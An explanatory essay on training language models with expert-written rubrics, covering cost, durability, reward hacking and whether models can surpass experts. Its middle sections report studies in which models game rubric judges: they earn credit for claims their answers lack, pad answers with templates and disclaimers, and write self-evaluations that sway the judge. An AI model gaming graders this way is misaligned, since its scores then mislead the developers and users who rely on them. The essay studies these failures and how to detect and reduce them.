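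Replacing tasks that have become too easy takes a lot of expert time. OpenAI chose the HealthBench Professional examples from 15,079 candidates, according to the abstract on Wizwand. It included examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models at about 3.5 times their normal frequency, and about a third of the final set came from physicians who were trying to make a model fail. The physicians therefore had to write many examples for each one that was still hard enough.

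### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

A model may stop learning from a rubric well before the rubric saturates. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They work at Scale AI, which sells rubrics and so has little to gain from showing that training on them can go wrong.

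In each field, the researchers did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models graded the answers to 300 test prompts against the same criteria. The researchers then looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected.

With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, in the panel's view, more than half of what the model was newly earning credit for was not in its answers. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again rose by about 25 points.

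On HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, the score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, though its training reward was still rising. The model trained with the stronger judge finished at 31.6%.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors of this kind as the stronger one, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. In a third of the 53,447 cases from all four runs, a criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted one. In the bicarbonate case, for example, a careless judge might credit an answer that gives the figure of 150 but leaves out the four hours. In about a fifth, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The judge also gave credit for things that an answer only implied.

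In *Rubric Dropout*, a later paper from Scale AI, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the same divergence in newer models. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also grade its answers to HealthBench's difficult questions. The score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. In science, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak within the 600 training steps.

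By then the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every answer reached the length limit. The training reward had risen to 95 to 98%, which left little room for improvement on the rubrics. Apparently, once a model learns a format that satisfies a set of rubrics, they provide little further training signal.

Criteria such as "well-organized" recur across the training set, so the model learned habits that earned credit on nearly every prompt. Repeated training on each rubric can't explain why the rubrics had become less useful by step 240. The 600 steps covered the training set about 1.3 times, so the model had seen only about half the prompts by then. A new rubric with the same stock criteria would already be less useful before the model first trained on it, and buying more of them would not help much.

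A cruder form of hacking had already appeared at Meta. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the AdvancedIF paper describes models writing long evaluations of their own answers, which led the judge to give credit. These evaluations may simply say that the answer meets the requirements. The paper proposes adding criteria that penalize this.

Training did damage even with the stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with that judge to those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. Training had lengthened the answers from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On a seven-point scale, they gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for conciseness.

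The rubrics explain much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. The model improved most on safety disclaimers, where its share of the available credit rose from 26% to 60%. Adding a standard warning to every answer is easy, and most of the rubrics didn't penalize it.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to professionals' rubrics. The judges without rubrics had instructions to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, which may have made them stricter about long answers than a patient would be. And the criteria in both Scale AI studies came from RubricHub, a collection that models generated. HealthBench's physicians put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content, more than twice the share in those criteria.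 The physicians' rubrics might therefore last longer in training, but neither study trained a model on them.

### Better criteria or a better judge

The stronger judge reduced the decline in the panel's overall quality ratings from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. It also costs little compared with the attempts it grades. Even with the stronger judge, the untrained model won most comparisons, so the remaining loss probably came from what the rubrics rewarded. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this by rewriting the criteria.

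Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, changed the criteria and kept the judge the same. They start from a formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the multiplier for an answer with a reward of 1.0 is about 150 times the multiplier for one with a reward of 0.5. The model therefore concentrates on the highest-reward answers, so a mistake in ranking two excellent answers does far more harm than a mistake in ranking two poor ones.

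A first-draft rubric tends to misjudge strong answers, because two of them often meet all its criteria and tie. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 draft a rubric, score a pool of answers from strong models, and take the top two. GPT-4.1 then looked for a difference between them and added it to the rubric. They repeated this four times for each task. In one medical case, two answers tied until the model added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

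They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Criteria used in training | Wins in health | HealthBench | Wins in finance | *PRBench* finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| Refined on four pairs of strong, varied answers | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 30.2% |

In longer runs, the model trained on first-draft rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while the model trained on refined rubrics kept its gains for much longer before declining. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini throughout, so better criteria delayed the decline without a better judge.

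GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, which may have favored the refined version. Scores on the two benchmarks, which use professionals' criteria, rose by less. The refined rubrics also drew on strong models' answers, which weren't used for the first drafts. In health, just training the model to imitate such answers produced a higher win rate (25.8%) than reinforcement learning with the first-draft rubrics.

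Better criteria and a better judge correct different errors. A strong judge stops the model from earning credit for things it hasn't written, and sharper criteria keep a padded answer from being scored as excellent. Neither project trained models with both weak and strong judges on both plain and refined rubrics, so their results don't show how the two improvements combine.

### Repairs with and without an expert

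Some repairs need an expert, who can read attempts from late in training, find out how the model is earning credit, and rewrite the criteria. Surge AI's practice of editing a correct answer until the judge's verdict should change guards against the most common failure. An expert who deletes "four hours" from the answer can see at once whether the verdict changes. Mehta and colleagues treat this calibration as protection against reward hacking, since a model in training quickly learns to exploit the judge's errors.

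Penalties for mistakes particular to a field also need an expert to write them. They add time to each rubric because, unlike the list of what a good answer contains, the list of possible mistakes has no natural end. An expert also can't foresee every trick a model will find.

General faults, such as excess length, are cheaper to deal with. HealthBench Professional takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which needs no medical knowledge. A developer can also check whether an answer's claims have any support. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with five different rewards, three of which are in the table. Models wrote their rubrics, which listed the points a good answer should cover.

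| Reward | Answers with no unsupported claim | Share of points covered | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16 |
| Rubric alone | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36 |
| Support check alone | 41.2% | 33.4% | 12 |
| Rubric, support check and a comparison with the original model's answer | 27.3% | 49.9% | 25 |

Training on the rubric alone more than halved the share of fully supported answers, and training on the support check alone made the model say less. The combined reward improved on the original model in both respects. But training on the rubric alone produced the best results on creative writing and on an unrelated checklist test, so a laboratory that corrects too strongly for unsupported claims may lose some of the transfer to other tasks.

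Yang, Guo and colleagues used rubric dropout, which leaves out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria when calculating the reward at each training step. They left out the same criteria for every attempt in a group so that the rewards stayed comparable. A fixed template then earns credit less reliably, because the criterion it satisfies may not count at that step. The method adds no cost because the judge still grades every criterion in one call.

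Dropout raised the stronger judge's score late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It mostly slowed the decline after the peak and barely raised the peak itself. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did worse than leaving out none. POW3R, which puts more weight on the criteria that best separate the attempts, also did worse than leaving out none, perhaps because the model is learning to exploit those criteria.

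A laboratory can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training on it. In tests of *RubricArmor* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, criteria refined with the *Chasing the Tail* method picked the better of two answers 74.0% of the time. Criteria from a simple prompt did worse, and those from *RubricArmor* did better. Neither method needs a domain expert.

Knowing when to stop training would limit the damage from any remaining flaws. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a model began to exploit them, and tested an AI agent that looks for that moment in training logs. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the model itself. They generated answers with the rubric in the prompt, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to those answers with and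 without the rubric. The gap between the two stopped closing within about 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's reward gave no sign of the peak.

### What a short life does to the cost

Erdil and colleagues assumed that a laboratory would use each task in five runs. Nobody has published how many runs a professional's rubric is used in, so two runs may be as realistic as five. The table shows the combined cost of the task and its compute per run. For the task, it uses the earlier estimate of $570 for four hours of expert work and a price at the top of the usual range. For compute, it uses two of the earlier estimates for a run of 64 attempts.

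| Price of the task | Compute per run | Cost per run over five runs | Cost per run over two runs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $570 | $480 | $594 | $765 | 29% |
| $570 | $1,280 | $1,394 | $1,565 | 12% |
| $2,000 | $480 | $880 | $1,480 | 68% |
| $2,000 | $1,280 | $1,680 | $2,280 | 36% |

The expert's part of the cost rises by a factor of 2.5 in every row, but the increase matters most where the task is expensive and the compute is cheap. A laboratory doing ten runs on sets of 100,000 rubrics, at $570 per rubric, would need two sets if each lasted five runs and five sets if each lasted two. The bill would rise from $114 million to $285 million, which is still small beside a leading laboratory's spending on compute. Finding enough experts to write the additional 300,000 rubrics might be harder than paying them.

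Reward hacking can waste more money than the rubric cost. In the medical run of the dropout experiment, quality peaked at step 240 of 600, so the last 60% of training either didn't help or made the model worse. If compute costs $1,280 per task, a laboratory that didn't notice would waste about $770 of it, more than the $570 it had paid the expert.

Repairing a rubric can cost less per run than replacing it. A $570 rubric that lasts two runs costs $285 per run. If an expert then spent an hour closing its loopholes, for $142.50, and it lasted two more runs, the cost would fall to about $178 per run. Repair helps only if the model has been earning credit it doesn't deserve. A model that really meets every criterion needs a harder task, although the old one can still be used to train a weaker model.

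## Whether training on rubrics can produce skill beyond the experts' own

To replace worn-out rubrics, a laboratory needs experts who can still tell when the model's work falls short. If training can only bring a model up to those experts' level, their work stops being useful once the model reaches it. Silver and Sutton think that relying on human judgment imposes roughly this ceiling. Whether they are right depends partly on what "going beyond the experts" means, because people use the phrase for three different achievements.

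### Three meanings of "beyond"

It is easiest for a model to do better than a typical professional. Expert-data firms try to recruit people who are better than average, so a model that learned only what the author of the bicarbonate rubric knows could still treat that patient more safely than many doctors would. Doing better than the rubric's author is harder, because the model has to give answers that the author would not have given to the same question. Doing better than any professional ever has is harder still, and might mean finding a treatment no doctor has tried or proving a theorem no mathematician has proved.

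A model can beat most professionals and still fall well short of the best. Suppose its work on some kind of task is always better than 85% of professionals' work. If ten randomly chosen professionals did the same task, the model's version would be the best of the eleven only about one time in five, because 0.85¹⁰ is about 0.20. Against a hundred professionals, it would almost never come first. A test that compares a model with one professional at a time can show that it easily beats typical professionals, but provides very little evidence about whether it has caught up with the best.

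### How a model can pass the author of its rubric

Describing a good answer is usually easier than writing one, and reinforcement learning takes advantage of this. Suppose one attempt in 20 is better than anything the rubric's author could have written. A group of 16 attempts then has a 56% chance of containing at least one. If the rubric scores that attempt highest, the update makes similar answers more likely in later groups. The author never has to write such an answer, only criteria that separate it from the other 15.

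One experiment by Gunjal and colleagues fits this account. Qwen2.5-7B scored much higher on HealthBench after training on physicians' rubrics than after learning to imitate experts' answers. However, the test favours rubric training, and the two methods differ in other ways.

A rubric can also combine several people's knowledge. Suppose each of three physicians independently lists 70% of the points a good answer should cover. The chance that all three miss a given point is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so together they cover about 97%. A model trained on the combined list could give a fuller answer than any one of the physicians.

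Physicians learn from many of the same textbooks, so it is optimistic to assume that they miss points independently. Suppose 20% of the points would occur to none of them, and each thinks of 87.5% of the rest. Each physician still covers 70% of all the points, but pooling helps much less because their combined list can't cover more than 80%.

| Physicians | Coverage if they miss points independently | Coverage if 20% of the points occur to nobody |
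|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 79% |
| 3 | 97% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 80% |

In the last column, a third similar physician adds about one percentage point. A laboratory would do better to hire someone with a different background, such as a pharmacist or an intensive-care nurse.

Pooling experts' criteria also pools their mistakes. Independent experts rejected about 6% of the criteria in *PRBench*, and a merged list would contain every contributor's doubtful criteria unless somebody removed them. Contributors may also contradict each other. If two physicians recommend different doses, including both doesn't make the rubric more complete.

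Some firms already pool knowledge to a modest extent. At Surge AI, a second expert reviews each rubric, and the rubric's author can include good points from model responses they read before writing it. Training then pools knowledge across tasks. A model trained on rubrics from both cardiologists and dermatologists could outdo each group on the other's questions, even if it never matched either group in its own specialty.

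A model can also surpass the rubric's author by being more reliable, without knowing anything more. Suppose a physician knows all 20 points that an answer should include, but under time pressure remembers each one only 90% of the time. If the lapses are independent, only 12% of the physician's answers will be complete. A model that includes each point 99% of the time will give a complete answer 82% of the time. The judge applies the same 20 checks to every attempt, so training directly rewards thoroughness.

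### Approaches that nobody foresaw

None of this helps with a good idea that the rubric doesn't anticipate. In the bicarbonate example, attempt D earned the lowest reward in its group because it did not recommend about 150 milliequivalents. If D had recommended a different treatment that was better for the patient, it would have earned the same reward.

Training on a rubric sometimes gives no extra reward for a good idea. An attempt that meets every criterion and adds an insight none of them mentions earns the same reward as one that only meets the criteria, so GRPO reinforces both equally.

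How much room a rubric leaves for new approaches depends on its wording. The criterion "Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" accepts only one plan. "Recommends a treatment that reduces the acidity without correcting it too fast" would accept any plan that works, including one the expert who wrote it has never seen. But the judge would then have to decide whether an unfamiliar treatment would work, and it may be less able to do that than the expert. Putting the answer in the criterion, as Mehta and colleagues advise for factual points, makes the verdicts more reliable but also makes them depend on what the expert already believes.

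Tkachenko and colleagues tried to limit this problem in *Rubricon* by telling the model that writes the rubrics to avoid criteria too specific to one approach. But they say it is unclear whether their rubrics will still distinguish better answers from worse ones as models improve beyond those they tested.

An expert can revise a rubric after seeing a model try something unexpected. If a physician reads a model's answer and realizes that its treatment is better than the one the rubric rewards, the next version of the rubric can reward the new treatment. The model has then supplied an idea that the expert only had to recognize. A laboratory could repeat this many times, but it would stop working where even a good expert can't tell from the written answer that the new approach is better, as with a legal strategy whose value becomes clear only at trial.

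### Physicians' answers under physicians' criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) lets researchers compare the answers experts write with the criteria they set for a good answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by models, and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and it agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

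OpenAI also had physicians answer the questions. In tests with models from September 2024, physicians working without a model scored lowest, and physicians who edited the models' answers improved them. This suggests that the models and physicians each contributed something the other lacked. Perhaps the models covered more points and the physicians corrected errors. The Decoder reports that by April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians even when no one edited the models' answers.

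Handshake AI found the same weakness in the physicians' answers. Tkachenko and colleagues planned their experiments around benchmarks with expert material, but they treated HealthBench's human-written answers as examples rather than model solutions because the answers "do not score highly" under the benchmark's own rubrics.

By this measure, models have surpassed the experts who wrote the rubrics, but the measure favours long answers. *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning that points for one criterion can make up for missing another. *ClinConsensus* instead sets a threshold for how many of a case's 30 criteria an answer must cover. On HealthBench, a physician who replies to a worried patient in four sentences may miss points by leaving out six things that a colleague put in the rubric, even if the patient needs none of them. The physicians' low scores may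 therefore reflect professional brevity as much as gaps in their knowledge.

OpenAI's own figures suggest where its models gained. The table shows four models' scores on the whole benchmark, its hard conversations, and a subset that at least two physicians had validated.

| Model | All conversations | Hard conversations | Validated by two or more physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
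| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

Even GPT-4o did well on the validated subset. The models differed much more on the full benchmark, which includes many criteria that may reflect only one physician's view of a good answer. A physician could therefore lose many points for leaving out things that most colleagues would also leave out.

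HealthBench Professional is a fairer comparison. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each of which asks for the next reply in a conversation between a clinician and a model. Its scores adjust for length, which reduces the advantage of long answers. The physicians who wrote the comparison answers had unlimited time and internet access, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). The table combines the scores in that article with later ones from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

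| Who or what wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of its family | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |

The physicians earned less than half of the available credit on criteria that other physicians wrote, even with unlimited time. This would be expected if a rubric contains more than most individual professionals would think of. OpenAI deliberately included many cases that its own models had handled badly, so the models' lead over the physicians might be larger on ordinary questions. However, The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. A high score on written cases also may not carry over to a clinic.

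Neither test shows that rubrics caused the lead. GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians in April 2025, when the trade in expert rubrics was only beginning to grow, so that result probably didn't require buying rubrics on a large scale. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 led the physicians by 4.4 points on its own and by 15.3 points in the workspace for clinicians, so more than two-thirds of the larger lead came from the product built around the model. The Decoder says it is unclear how much of that gain comes from the clinical set-up and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

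Small open models give clearer evidence of what causes the gains. When Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on *Rubricon*'s rubrics, its HealthBench score rose by about 13 points, and the training clearly caused most or all of that gain. If the physicians' answers scored as poorly as the paper implies, the small model may have outscored them even before training, yet few patients would choose it over a doctor. Outscoring physicians on their own criteria is a real achievement, but the model is still far from being a better physician.

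### Professionals comparing work blind

Comparing work without a rubric avoids some of these problems, because a grader can reward a good idea that nobody listed beforehand. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to turn their own work into tasks, each with a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task took them about seven hours, and each one went through at least three rounds of human review.

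Other professionals from the same occupation then received the request with unlabelled pieces of work, ranked them, and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model made three attempts at each of the 220 public tasks, and three people graded each attempt. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

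In the 2025 paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In slides for ICLR 2026, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues put the best model at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored lower, at 82.3%, so differences of two or three points between models probably mean little.

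GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% means graders preferred the professional's work in only about one comparison in seven. The score counts ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. Even so, GPT-5.5 did better than people with many years of experience on most of these tasks. This is strong evidence that models have gone beyond experts in the easiest sense, but much weaker evidence that they have passed the best people in each occupation, because each task compares the model with one person.

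Scores on the test may also be close to the highest it can register. In the 2025 study, two experts who graded the same pair agreed 71% of the time. If every grader has the same chance of picking the better piece of work, that agreement rate implies a chance of about 82%. A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of comparisons. The true limit is probably higher, since graders presumably agree more often when one piece of work is plainly better, but it stays below 100% as long as experts disagree about what is good.

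Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated that models might become too good for comparison with human work to be useful, and suggested comparing them with stronger models' work instead. OpenAI's July 2026 results for GPT-5.6 include Elo ratings on GDPval-AA v2, a test that the firm Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted from GDPval. Elo ratings rank models by how often each beats the others. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1,494, so on the usual Elo scale Sol's work would be preferred about 81% of the time. Models have therefore probably moved further ahead of the professionals since April, but the ratings don't include a professional, so they don't show by how much.

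GDPval covers only part of professional work. Its tasks come with all the necessary context, and when Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models less context in a further experiment, the models did worse. The model also gets only one attempt at each task. GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. Experienced employees probably have their greatest advantage over newcomers in that work, so a model could win most GDPval comparisons and still be less useful than the person who wrote the tasks.

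Models also look less impressive on harder tests. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scored 12% on a benchmark that covers chip design, finance, law, biology and seven other fields. They chose the fields where they expect strong models to earn the most, and think it is a mistake to base benchmarks on each industry's share of the economy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.2% on OpenAI's internal test of management consulting. These low scores don't prove that professionals would do better, because showing that would require professionals' scores on the same tasks.

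GDPval also can't show why the models improved. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate against professionals by five points without further training, using a prompt that told it to check its work and look at its finished files as images. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and it cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5 and o3 also did better when they spent more effort on reasoning.

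Foody's report that GLM 4.7 improved on GDPval after training on Mercor's tasks is some evidence that expert tasks help. But the rise from 47.6% to 84.9% happened while laboratories also had more compute, new models and better software for agents. Nobody outside the laboratories can say how much of the rise came from rubrics.

### Outside the tests

HealthBench does not track whether patients recover, and GDPval does not track what happens after someone acts on a report. A grader may prefer a model's sales plan to a professional's, but customers determine which plan would sell more. A model could therefore beat experts on both tests and still serve patients or clients worse. It could also serve them better than the tests suggest, for example if graders penalize an unfamiliar approach that would have worked.

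OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examined whether business users turn to its strongest models more when those models improve on GDPval. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), departments where GPT-5.6 made larger gains on the test tended to increase their use faster. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34. With so few departments, a correlation at least this strong would arise about 15% of the time even if gains and growth in use were unrelated. Greater use also doesn't show that a model does better work than a colleague, since people may use it more because it is cheaper or faster.

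OpenAI also says its finance department used the company's Codex agent to review 24,771 K-1s, the U.S. tax forms that show each partner's share of a business's income, and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. OpenAI is describing its own product, and the comparison covers speed, not whether the reviewers caught more errors.

Even good records of results would often measure a person and a model working together. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 68% of deployed agents took ten or fewer steps before a person intervened. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but where a professional still corrects the model's work, a good outcome doesn't show whether it came from the model's skill or the professional's.

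### When a program decides

Models have helped produce mathematical results that no expert had. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-5.5, working with custom software, helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before some kind of order is certain to appear in it. For example, any group of six people must include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. The proof concerns how these numbers grow when the two groups have different sizes. It was later checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-open mathematical problems.

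In the most demanding sense, skill beyond the experts' own doesn't depend on any expert's opinion of the answer. Lean, the proof checker AlphaProof used, accepts any valid proof, however strange the method. A rubric for a theorem about a network would probably list the steps its writer expected, such as a particular way of dividing up the network, and a proof that avoided those steps would lose points.

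However, grading answers with a program does not by itself remove the experts' limits. DeepSeek's model could solve its mathematics problems by any route, a freedom most rubrics don't allow, but it practised only on questions whose answers somebody already knew. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, a medical test in which programs check whether a model has correctly updated a simulated patient record and rubrics grade its reasoning. A program can confirm that the record contains the right prescription only if somebody has already decided which prescription is right, whereas a proof checker doesn't need the answer in advance.

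A program's verdict also has to match what people want. Mehta and colleagues criticize IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions using 25 kinds of requirement that a program can check, such as word counts and forbidden characters. A model can pass by writing nonsense that avoids, say, commas and the letter c. The match is unusually close in mathematics because a valid proof is what a mathematician wants, though people still decide which theorems are worth proving.

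The published facts don't show that program-checked rewards took these models past the experts, or that rubrics could not have done so. Lean verified the Ramsey proof after the model had found it, which shows that the proof is correct but not what kind of reward the model trained on. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which would fit a model trained on many expert rubrics or on none. The models that found new mathematics may have learned useful habits from rubrics, such as checking each condition of a problem, and the models that beat professionals on GDPval may have learned careful reasoning from program-checked mathematics.

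Recent results suggest that gains on tests a program can score don't reliably bring equal gains in professional work. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% about two months later. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, the score rose from 73.5% to 100%. Yet Artificial Analysis rated Astra about 45 points below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, so graders would be expected to prefer Astra's work about 44% of the time. Astra may have put in less effort, as it took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45. Astra did beat Sol on a test of business software and on one of reasoning over professional documents. On the document test, it met every criterion in 31% of its attempts, compared with 27% for Sol.
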